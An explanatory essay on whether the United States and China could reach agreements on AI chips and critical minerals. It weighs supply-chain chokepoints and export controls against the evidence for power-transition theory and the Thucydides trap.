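# Can rival powers agree on AI chips and supply chains? Power transition, the Thucydides trap and the United States and China

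## What could the United States and China agree on, and what does each control?

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best-known are the data-centre GPUs made by Nvidia, an American company, and the Ascend series made by Huawei, a Chinese one. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and China has in turn restricted the sale of minerals that American industry needs.

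Commentators often explain the contest between the United States and China with one of two theses about rising and established powers. Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power catches up with the strongest state. The Thucydides trap is Graham Allison's name for the dangerous stress that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Both theses are about war, and whether they also bear on the chances of an agreement about chips depends partly on what each government has to bargain with.

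The United States counts as the established power because it is the strongest state in the present international order and had the most say in its rules. It led the founding of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and it still has the larger economy at market exchange rates. China counts as the rising power because its capabilities have grown faster. Its output was roughly an eighth of American output in 2000 and nearly two-thirds in 2024. The usual account of the chip dispute follows the same lines. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, summarises that account as one in which Washington restricts China's access to keep a technological edge and Beijing sees an attempt to contain its growth. These roles fit some industries badly, such as rare earth refining, where China is the incumbent and the United States is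 trying to catch up.

### How an AI chip is made

American firms dominate the design of AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI compute, the capacity for training and running AI models, at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the total, Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, and Huawei's provide a small but growing share. The American firms have their chips made in factories in Asia.

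Those factories depend on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It shipped 48 of them in 2025 and holds about 83 percent of the lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. US-led controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines and its best "immersion" DUV machines in China, but the company still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, or some €9 billion, to come from China, Euronext reports.

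Foundries fabricate chips that other firms design. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had 75 percent of this market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 6 percent, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5 percent. These figures include older and simpler chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

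AI processors need data delivered quickly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three HBM makers for the second quarter of 2026, with South Korea's SK Hynix holding 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent. China's CXMT is not listed, though its share of DRAM, the broader class of memory, rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year.

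Packaging, the last step in the factory, joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

AI accounts for a much larger share of demand at some of these stages than at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, the processor part of the chip. Phones and ordinary computers use much of the remaining advanced logic. A limit on HBM or CoWoS, whether imposed by one country or agreed with others, would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit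 on advanced fabrication would also affect phones and ordinary computers.

Finished chips go to data centres, and the United States has 5,427 of these, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the machines are located, and it credits rented machines to the cloud company that owns them. Chinese companies own far less, although they can rent capacity overseas.

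A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few firms or countries control and that is hard to replace. EUV lithography, advanced fabrication, HBM and CoWoS packaging are all chokepoints, and Micron is the only American firm among those that control them. US control over the chain depends on American chip designers, American tools in foreign factories, and considerable cooperation from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

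### The minerals China controls

The United States depends on China for several minerals, including rare earths. Rare earths are a group of up to 17 metallic elements, and their most important use here is in strong permanent magnets for vehicles, electronics and weapons. They are not rare in the Earth's crust, but they are hard to separate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026), even a high-grade deposit usually contains less than 10 percent rare earths by weight, and the minerals may bind several of the elements tightly together, along with radioactive thorium or uranium.

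China mines about 60 percent of the world's rare earths, processes about 90 percent and makes about 94 percent of the magnets, according to the same report. The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Geology explains only part of China's lead. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, attributes the lead to long-term investment with government support, at home and in foreign mines.

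Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium ore, and germanium of zinc ores and coal. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, reports for the US Geological Survey that China accounts for 99 percent of primary gallium production and that the United States has produced none since 1987. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, calls China the leading germanium producer but gives no share, because most producers do not publish their output. Compound Semiconductor's *China suspends US export ban on Ga and Ge and Sb* includes a consultancy's estimate that China produces nearly 60 percent of refined germanium.

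China's share of the gallium supply gives it less power than one might think. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, found that international prices for high-purity gallium and germanium rose by over 200 percent during the restrictions, yet American industry did not consume less. Schnebele's figures are consistent with this finding, with reported American gallium consumption at 18,700 kilograms in 2024 and an estimated 19,000 in 2025. The United States spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025, and buyers who need so little can put up with a very high price.

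Rare earths gave China more leverage. After it imposed export controls on seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers cut or paused production. The IEA (2026) estimates that fully enforcing the wider controls China announced that October would endanger $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China.

AI chips are made of silicon, and the AI industry relies on gallium, germanium and rare earths mostly indirectly. Gallium compounds go into lasers and communications circuits, and germanium goes into optical fibre. Rare earth magnets matter most to carmakers and arms manufacturers. Trading chips for minerals would therefore mean exchanging very different goods. This can make a bargain easier, since each side may give up what it values less, but it leaves no obvious rate of exchange.

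Both sides are also gradually losing control of their chokepoints, and using a chokepoint speeds this up because it gives customers a reason to pay for a substitute. The IEA projects that the top refiner's share of rare earths will fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects are completed on time. It estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost around $60 billion over a decade, which is small compared with the value of the production at risk. In lithography, the Chinese firm Aishengna is now trying to compete with ASML in immersion DUV. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Euronext that American controls had created the business case for Chinese lithography.

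### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

An export control is a national rule that forbids sales of goods, software or services abroad or requires a licence for them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items with technical thresholds for each. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Officials judge applications case by case or under a stated presumption, and a "presumption of denial" is close to a ban. China's Ministry of Commerce also runs a licensing system. Licensing is useful in bargaining because a government can speed up, delay or refuse approvals without writing a new law.

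Most countries' export controls apply to goods that leave their own territory. The American foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that foreign companies make abroad. For the rule to apply, the maker must have used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and the regulations must name the item's destination, buyer or use. Such an item needs an American licence even if it contains no American part and never enters the United States.

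Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's plants contain American equipment, so the chip is a "direct product" of American technology. If the chip's performance exceeds the threshold in US export controls and the customer is in China, TSMC may not deliver it without Washington's permission. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because a breach could bring heavy penalties and cut off its supply of American tools. Bradford and colleagues stress that the October 2022 controls applied to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

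China has since written a similar rule. In October 2025 it announced controls on products from other countries that contain Chinese rare earths or whose makers use Chinese technology, then suspended the controls for a year, according to the IEA. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would thus determine what Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies may sell, even if their governments took no part in the talks.

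### Five kinds of arrangement

"A deal on chips" can mean very different things, and a theory that makes one of them unlikely may have no bearing on another.

In an exchange of access, each side lets the other buy something it had withheld, most obviously chips for minerals. In July 2025, the United States lifted weeks-old restrictions on selling chip-design software to China after China agreed to approve rare earth exports again. A government can create something to trade by imposing a restriction and later offering to remove it. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony in retaliation for American controls on memory chips, according to Compound Semiconductor.

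A supply promise is a promise not to cut off the other side's supplies. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines one made in the November 2025 truce. The White House said that China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, and that this would in effect end controls in place since 2023. China published no equally detailed account. Its commerce ministry suspended the December 2024 ban for one year but did not mention the 2023 licensing requirements. The two governments may therefore have understood the promise differently.

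Exchanges of access and supply promises open up trade. In a negotiated limit, rivals agree to restrict the making, sale, ownership or use of AI hardware, through either joint denial or caps. Under joint denial, the two powers together keep certain hardware from third parties. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the parties would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, by default, refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that they compare include export controls on AI chips. China, now a target of such controls, would have to help administer them.

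Caps restrict the parties themselves, and can limit the number of chips that factories produce, the compute that a country may own or the compute used in a single training run. Two of the eight proposals contain production caps. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use an agreed cap on training compute as one of their examples, and examine how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was complying. They also concede that such cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. This is a problem for advocates of caps, because a government that expects those measures to work has little reason to limit itself.

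Finally, the two countries could agree to hold talks and set up incident channels, neither of which limits hardware. Talks let officials compare their views of a danger. An incident channel is a standing line, like the hotlines between nuclear powers, that lets one government ask another about an alarming event before acting on a guess. American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed its risks but issued no joint statement.

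## What does power-transition theory predict?

Power-transition theory includes none of the arrangements just described. Organski published the theory in *World Politics* (1958). He thought a state's rank depended more on economic growth than on its army and alliances, which most scholars then used to explain it.

### Why latecomers catch up

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top, a few great powers just below it, and then middle powers, small powers and (in 1958) colonies. The dominant power and its friends run the international order and get most of its benefits. A great power that grew strong after the rules were set had no part in writing them and may benefit little from them.

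Countries move up the pyramid mainly by industrialising. In what Organski called the stage of potential power, a country is poor and mostly agricultural, and its government can draw little power from even a huge population. Power rises fast in the stage of transitional growth, when people move from farms to factories and the state learns to tax and organise them. In the stage of power maturity, the country still gets richer, but more slowly, and its power falls relative to countries that industrialised later.

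Latecomers grow faster than the leader, partly because they can copy machines and methods that the leader had to invent. How large their economies become depends largely on their populations. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it can match total American output with about a quarter of the output per person.

Organski and Jacek Kugler developed the theory and tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power mainly by gross national product, which reflects both population and productivity. They found that great powers defeated in the world wars returned to their expected growth path within about 20 years, a recovery they called the phoenix factor.

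Both books treat growth as a domestic process that outsiders can do little to stop. American controls on chips are based on the opposite assumption, at least for one industry. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, argues that the theory neglects why a dominant power fails to prevent a challenger's rise. One reason Duan gives is that a rising state may accommodate the stronger one early on, which makes it hard to recognise as a future challenger.

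Organski did not think his theory would hold for ever. *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim, 1992) notes that Organski expected large, sudden shifts in power to become less likely once all states were industrially advanced, and thought scholars would then need a new theory.

### Parity and dissatisfaction

Power-transition theory predicts that a major war is likely when a rising power has reached parity with the dominant power and is also dissatisfied. By convention, parity means having 80 to 120 percent of the dominant power's capabilities. A dissatisfied power wants to change the rules or the division of benefits. Both conditions are needed because a much weaker state cannot hope to win a war over the rules, and a satisfied state has no reason to fight one.

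Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in explanations of preventive war the declining power attacks while it still can.

Balance-of-power theory, the main rival account, holds that peace is safest when power is evenly spread, because no state can then be confident of victory. It also holds that states form alliances to keep any one of them from becoming too strong. Organski argued instead that a large imbalance keeps the peace better, because the dominant power can get most of what it wants without fighting and the weaker states do not dare to attack.

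The two theories have different implications for Washington and Beijing. According to balance-of-power theory, their relationship could become steadier as China approaches equality with the United States. Organski's theory predicts that the years around parity will be the most dangerous, unless China has come to accept the international order by then.

### What the early evidence shows

Kugler and Organski summarised their evidence in a 1989 retrospective, *The Power Transition*. They sorted pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1980 by their relative power and counted the major wars, which they defined as wars with great powers on both sides and more battle deaths than earlier wars. They found no major wars in the 4 cases where one state was clearly stronger, and none in the 6 where the two were at parity but neither overtook the other. In the 10 cases where one overtook the other, there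 were 5 major wars.

In these data, overtaking is necessary but not sufficient for major war, since no major war occurred without it but half of the overtakings passed without a major war. Kugler and Organski explain the peaceful overtakings by arguing that the rising powers were satisfied. Their figures do not test this explanation because they sort the cases only by power.

If power had no bearing on war and the five wars were scattered at random over the 20 cases, all five would fall among the 10 overtakings less than 2 percent of the time. But 20 cases are too few to establish that overtaking is necessary for war. Even if the true chance of war without overtaking were one in four, all ten cases without overtaking would be peaceful about 6 percent of the time. Reclassifying a single war would also break the rule.

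The cases are not independent either, because one world war can account for several of the warring pairs. Kim raises this problem about his own data and notes that other tests of the theory, including Organski and Kugler's, also split large wars into pairs. He treats significance tests on such data as only a rough guide to the strength of a relationship.

### Later tests with more cases

Houweling and Siccama (1992) reported a larger test in *Escalation to world war*. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly 20 years and took every pair of major powers in each period, for a total of 119 cases. They treated two states as equal if their scores on an existing index of national capabilities were within 20 percent of each other. They counted the pairs that fought each other in any war with a major power on each side, a looser standard than Kugler and Organski's.

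| Study | Cases | War when power was unequal | War at parity without overtaking | War with overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kugler and Organski | Great powers, 1860–1980 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Houweling and Siccama | Three or four strongest powers, 1816–1975 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Houweling and Siccama | All major powers, 1816–1975 | 17 of 75 (23%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |

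When one major power overtakes another, war is about twice as frequent as usual, and among the strongest powers it is about three times as frequent. In these figures, parity without overtaking makes no visible difference, which counts against treating the 80 percent mark as the start of a danger zone.

Overtaking was also not necessary for war in these cases. Of the 33 pairs that fought, 21 did so without one power overtaking the other. A government that relied on the theory to predict war would have missed most of these conflicts, but only 3 of the 11 among the strongest powers.

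Some of the "overtakings" result from how the data were coded. When a state joined the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama counted it as having overtaken that member. The United States entered this way in 1900 and China in 1950, although their real growth had been more gradual.

In some periods it is also unclear whether the overtaking or the war came first, because the two count as connected if they fall within the same 20 years. This affects the world wars less, because two of the periods end in 1914 and 1939, when those wars began. Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive" and point out that a correlation does not explain what people were fighting for.

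Houweling and Siccama also found six cases in which one of the strongest states took part in an overtaking but fought no other top-ranking power in the same period. Three were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, and the researchers point to nuclear deterrence as what set those three apart. If they are right, evidence from before 1945 probably overstates the danger of war between Washington and Beijing today.

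Kim applied the theory to the years from 1648 to 1815, before industrialisation, a period Organski had not meant it to cover. He measured power by army size, population and naval strength, and added the support each side could expect from allies. He found that war was most likely when the challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant power.

Kim also estimates the size of the effect. If *x* is the weaker side's power as a share of the stronger side's, with allies included, he computes the probability of war as

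p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.139x)).

As *x* rises from 0.15, about the lowest value in his data, to 1, the probability rises from 0.62 to 0.96, an increase of 0.34. The increase is more informative than the two probabilities themselves because the formula leaves out everything else in his model, but the size of the increase also depends on the starting point.

Alliances also matter in the chip dispute because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control much of what the United States needs in order to deny China advanced chips. Under Kim's version of the theory, comparing only the United States and China would therefore overstate how close China is to parity.

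None of these counts of war and overtaking measures dissatisfaction, which is hard to observe. One method is to compare alliances, on the assumption that a state whose allies differ from the dominant power's does not share its interests. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, used military spending instead. They treated an unusually large military build-up by the challenger as a sign of commitment to changing the status quo, and a build-up by the dominant power as a sign of commitment to defending it. War was significantly more likely at parity, and also when the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant power's.

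This tested the theory's second condition separately, but the measure is open to doubt. A state may arm because it is afraid, or because it has already decided to fight. If it has already decided, the build-up is a step towards war, so it is unsurprising that war tends to follow.

The results also depend on how power is measured. In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) recall that Organski and Kugler found support only among contenders for dominance, while Houweling and Siccama found it among all major powers. De Soysa, Oneal and Park repeated Houweling and Siccama's study with two other measures, gross domestic product (GDP) and the Correlates of War index, which combines troops, military spending, energy use, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. They found substantial support for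 the theory, but the strength of that support depended on the measure and on which states counted as major powers.

Another fault of the Correlates of War index is that a country's score depends partly on which other countries are in the comparison. Changing the list can make one country appear to overtake another when it didn't, or hide an overtaking that did happen.

### Do power transitions cause wars, or result from them?

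Lebow and Valentino's *Lost in transition* (2009) rejects most of the theory. They argue that almost no state has ever stood at the top of Organski's pyramid, able to order the international system for long at the other major powers' expense. They find that power transitions are very rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth and have mostly been peaceful. They also conclude that war causes transitions more often than it results from them, and that when rising and dominant powers do fight, neither side's main aim is to revise or defend the international order.

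This disagreement is partly about what to count. Houweling and Siccama count every case in which one major power passes another and find 26, but changes at the very top are much rarer. Organski's original argument was about changes at the top, which are also the cases that matter for the United States and China.

The theory's defenders can accept that most transitions were peaceful. They never claimed that overtaking is enough to cause war, and they expect peace when the rising power is satisfied. But this defense works only if they can tell which rising powers were satisfied without looking at whether war broke out. Otherwise they could call a rising power dissatisfied whenever there was a war and satisfied whenever there wasn't, and no outcome could count against the theory. Lemke and Werner's measure was an attempt to judge satisfaction independently of the outcome.

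Defenders of the theory had addressed the shortage of cases before Lebow and Valentino wrote. Lemke (2002), in *Regions of War and Peace*, treats each region as a smaller pyramid with its own dominant state and local order. He tested the theory in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America and found that parity and dissatisfaction go with war there too, although the size of the effect varies. These tests are useful because most others rely on European great powers after 1815. But a war between two neighbours over their local order is very different from a conflict between two nuclear powers over the rules of the world economy.

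Organski and Kugler found that defeated great powers recover within 20 years, a pattern known as the phoenix factor. If this pattern holds, wars change the ranking of states only temporarily, and growth decides it in the long run. But 20 years is long enough for the winners to write new rules, as the United States and its allies did after 1945.

The evidence for a link between overtaking and war is fairly good, at least for the strongest states before 1945. There is much less evidence for Organski's proposed mechanism, in which a dissatisfied challenger fights to change the international order, and the statistical evidence does not adequately rebut Lebow and Valentino's objection about motives.

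### Is China at parity with the United States?

Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958, but he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States, as Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*. Whether the two countries are now at parity depends mostly on how one converts yuan into dollars.

At market exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts American output of $32.64 trillion in 2026 and Chinese output of $21.55 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). China therefore has

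21.55 / 32.64 = 66 percent

of American output, well below the 80 percent at which parity begins. It would need about $26.1 trillion to get there. If its output in dollars grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, it would reach parity in about ten years and draw level in about twenty-one. Recent years have not followed such a path. The ratio was about 71 percent in 2020 and had fallen to 64 percent by 2025.

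The alternative is purchasing-power parity (PPP), a conversion that allows for lower prices in China. ("Parity" here refers to prices and has nothing to do with parity between states.) At PPP, the IMF's 2026 figures are $44.55 trillion for China and $32.64 trillion for the United States, and the ratio is

44.55 / 32.64 = 136 percent.

At PPP, China is above the parity zone, which ends at 120 percent, and has passed through it without a war. At market rates, China has not yet entered the zone, so the dangerous period has not begun.

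Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, prefers market exchange rates for questions of geopolitical power. He argues that if the two countries compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the amount that dollars and yuan can buy abroad is what matters. Paul Krugman takes the opposite view, partly because exchange rates are so volatile. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes in its projections that real exchange rates stay at their average level of August 2026, so a large move in the yuan would change the market-rate comparison.

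Frankel replies that the PPP figures are unstable too. Statisticians cut their estimate of China's 2005 output by 40 percent after a new price survey, then later raised it by about 20 percent. A 40 percent revision is enough to move a country from one end of the parity zone to the other.

It is unclear which conversion suits Organski's theory better. A government pays its soldiers and shipyards in its own currency at local prices, so PPP seems the better guide to how large a war effort it could sustain. Market exchange rates are the better guide to its ability to buy imports such as foreign chipmaking machines.

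Measured by PPP, China overtook the United States in 2017, according to Frankel. If PPP is the right measure, this would be one more overtaking without war so far. But nine years is a short test, since Houweling and Siccama allowed up to 20 years for war to follow.

Forecasts differ just as widely. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses a broader measure of national capabilities and runs 29 scenarios. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. Frankel (2026) thinks China may not pass the United States in output at market exchange rates for many decades, if ever, because its population has peaked and its productivity is growing more slowly. In Organski's terms, China may be reaching power maturity before it catches up.

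### What the theory implies for cooperation

The standard example of a peaceful transition is the United States overtaking Britain. Power-transition theorists argue that it was peaceful because the United States was broadly content with the order Britain had led. Satisfied powers can pass each other in peace, so the distribution of benefits matters as well as the distribution of power. Governments can change the distribution of benefits far more quickly than they can change growth rates or population.

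The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect a rising power to refuse agreements, but it suggests that a dissatisfied one will resist those that lock in a division of benefits it already thinks unfair. A cap that fixed each country's computing power in proportion to what it has today would preserve the American lead, and China could object to it for the same reasons it objects to the export controls. China might find equal caps fairer, but the United States would have to give up an advantage.

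Chip policy also affects both of the theory's conditions. Withholding chips may slow China's growth and so delay parity, but it also gives Beijing a new grievance. Selling the chips has the opposite effects. Organski and his successors offer no way to weigh one effect against the other, so both supporters and opponents of export controls can appeal to the theory.

Most versions of power-transition theory also assume that the dominant power is satisfied, since it did the most to write the rules. This is doubtful for the United States, which has raised tariffs on both friends and rivals and has for years blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization. Some later scholars allow that the dominant power may also be dissatisfied. If both powers want to change the rules, a negotiated limit on chips would have to offer something to each.

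## What is the Thucydides trap, and does history support it?

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, named his thesis after Thucydides, the Athenian historian who chronicled the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. In the translation Allison uses, Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and "the fear that this instilled in Sparta", made war inevitable. *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”* (Misenheimer, 2019) traces the first printed use of "Thucydides Trap" to a January 2011 *New York Times* article about a Chinese state visit. *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (De Guzman, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping raised the trap with Donald Trump in May 2026.

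### Fear, entitlement and small crises

Allison made his case in *The Thucydides Trap*, a 2015 article for *The Atlantic*, and at greater length in his 2017 book *Destined for War*. As a state rises, he argues, its leaders grow more confident, remember old injustices and demand a larger say, an attitude he calls entitlement. The ruling state's leaders see these demands as ungrateful, because the rising state grew rich under the system they built. They become fearful and determined to defend the status quo.

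In these conditions a small crisis can become a large war. Athens and Sparta fought after each backed an ally in a quarrel between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra. In 1914 the crisis began with the murder of an archduke. Allison thinks leaders could normally contain such events, but that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, each reaction provokes another until the leaders reach an outcome none of them wanted.

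The ruling power may fear the rising one even if the rising one means no harm. Allison cites a 1907 memorandum in which Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, argued that Britain should worry more about Germany's capabilities than its conduct. Crowe reasoned that a German navy stronger than Britain's would endanger Britain whatever Germany intended.

Allison wrote in 2015 that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China in the coming decades was "more likely than not". He also wrote that war was not inevitable, but that past rivals had avoided it only through "huge, painful adjustments" on both sides. *Destined for War* sets out four strategies for Washington: accommodate China, undermine it, negotiate a long peace, or redefine the relationship. ChinaFile's *Graham Allison on Avoiding the Thucydides Trap* (2019) summarises an interview from that year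 in which he called for new rules that take account of China's growth. So Allison does not think the trap rules out agreements.

According to power-transition theory, the challenger starts the war, and only if it is dissatisfied. Allison gives more weight to the ruling power's fear, which could lead it to strike first, and he treats resentment as a normal result of a power's rise. Jack Levy shows why this difference matters in his review in an *H-Diplo* roundtable by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020). America's peaceful overtaking of Britain fits power-transition theory if Americans were satisfied, but Levy considers it a problem for Allison.

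The difference also matters for an agreement with China, because Allison's reasoning suggests that Washington would fear China even if China were content with the rules.

### The sixteen cases

Allison led a team at Harvard's Belfer Center that looked for every instance since 1500 in which a rising power had threatened to displace a major ruling one. The center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases, 12 of which ended in war. An earlier version, which Misenheimer quotes, had 11 wars in 15 cases.

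According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team started from general histories and noted every rivalry that the historians described as between a rising and a ruling power. Where historians disagreed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. It defined war as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met its criteria, so the trap would leave most wars unexplained even if Allison were right. The team set no threshold for how much power had to shift, and it concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

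The four peaceful cases have less in common than one might hope. Portugal and Spain came close to war in the 1490s over the lands Columbus had reached. Neither was in a good position to fight, and both crowns feared that the pope, who had proposed a dividing line, would excommunicate them. They agreed to move the line in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. The treaty held even after explorers discovered that Spain had got a much better share of the Americas.

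Around 1900 Britain gave way to the United States in disputes from Alaska to Venezuela. It faced threats closer to home, and its naval chief expected to lose a war with the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for over four decades. Most historians credit nuclear weapons, but Allison's team also mentions unwritten limits on how the two competed and the arms agreements that began in 1972. In the last case, reunified Germany became the leading power in Europe after 1990. It tied its economy to its neighbours' and chose not to build armed forces to match its wealth, helped by the American military presence.

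In the first three of these cases, leaders on at least one side thought a war would be ruinous. Allison's point about painful adjustments on both sides fits less well, because Britain made a series of concessions to the United States and, according to a historian his team quotes, got nothing in return.

One of the 12 wars followed an attempt to cut off a rival's essential supplies. The United States embargoed oil to Japan in August 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. The parallel with chips is limited, because Japan needed imported oil to run its navy, whereas China can run its economy and navy without Nvidia's best chips. But the case shows that a country can see being cut off as a threat to its survival, even if Washington sees it as an alternative to war.

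### Can 12 wars in 16 cases support a forecast?

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, makes three objections, beginning with the definitions. It is unclear from the Belfer Center's criteria whether a rising power that closed a fifth of the gap in output would count, or whether it would matter if this took ten years or fifty. The case file includes Germany's rise since the 1990s, even though Germany, Britain and France were allies, but leaves out the American takeover of France's role in Indochina. With this much freedom, a researcher can unintentionally choose cases that suit the theory.

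The First World War shows how much these choices matter. Allison's team treats it mainly as a contest between a ruling Britain and a rising Germany. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy replies that the Anglo-German naval race was basically over by 1912 and that Germany feared Russia's growth most. The case file discusses this fear too, as a second trap. But that makes Germany the rising power in one pair and the threatened power in the other, and a theory that allows both can fit a great many wars.

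Hanania also objects that Allison leaves out other possible causes. Much besides the balance of power has changed in 500 years. Countries are far richer, leaders can talk to each other within minutes, satellites make it harder to misjudge a rival's strength, and several great powers have nuclear weapons. A pattern from the age of dynastic wars may no longer hold under these conditions.

Finally, Hanania argues that Allison selected pairs of states that were already rivals, which would leave out any rising state that challenged nobody. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about everyone with a strong upper body.

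The Belfer Center responds to the charge of selection bias by saying that it looked for every case instead of taking a sample. But Hanania objects to how it defines a case. If a rising power must threaten a ruling one to be included, the case file can show at best how often such threats lead to war, not how often rapid growth does. Rosemary Foot gives the example of Japan in Jackson, White and Morley's *Book Review Roundtable*. In 1990 some 68 percent of Americans thought Japan's economic threat was greater than the Soviet military one, yet Japan's postwar rise is not among the 16 cases.

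Adding the 14 further cases that the Belfer Center has under review would weaken the result. Hanania counts 7 wars among them, which would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent. If war and peace were equally likely, chance would produce at least 12 wars in 16 cases about 4 percent of the time, and at least 19 in 30 about 10 percent of the time. The claim that war is more likely than not therefore passes the usual 5 percent test only on the shorter list. Hanania argues that without clearer definitions, nobody can decide whether the extra cases belong.

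Allison answered some of this in advance. In an appendix to his book, which Hanania quotes, he agrees that his set of cases is too small to support statistical laws and says he only wanted "to explore a phenomenon". The Belfer Center's *Applied History* likewise calls the 12 wars a warning and says that history offers no "script for the future". But Allison also used the count to forecast that war was more likely than not, and a forecast needs more evidence than a warning.

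### A replication, and a change after 1945

Students and faculty at New York University (NYU) repeated the project using the same definitions and literature. They found 21 cases but excluded three that they thought were mainly about religion or royal succession and so had little bearing on the United States and China. Of the remaining 18, 12 ended in war. When they removed two such cases from Harvard's list, 14 were left, of which 10 ended in war.

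The two results are too close to tell apart with so few cases. They suggest that other people who read the same histories will draw up a roughly similar list, but not that the categories make sense. NYU's researchers also think war is the wrong thing to measure, and would rather measure the quality of relations between the two states. That measure would be far more useful for a dispute over chips, because rivals can be at peace and still refuse to cooperate.

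| Cases counted | Cases | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's earlier count | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Belfer Center case file | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Case file without religious and dynastic rivalries, from NYU | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Replication without such rivalries, from NYU | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Case file plus 14 cases under review, from Hanania | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| The same 30 cases, before about 1950 | 23 | 18 | 78% |
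| The same 30 cases, since about 1950 | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The choice of list matters much less than the choice of period. If three in four such rivalries still ended in war, the chance of so few wars among the seven recent cases would be about 1 in 750. The contrast between periods probably exaggerates the change, since at least one recent case was among close allies, but it is hard to explain away entirely.

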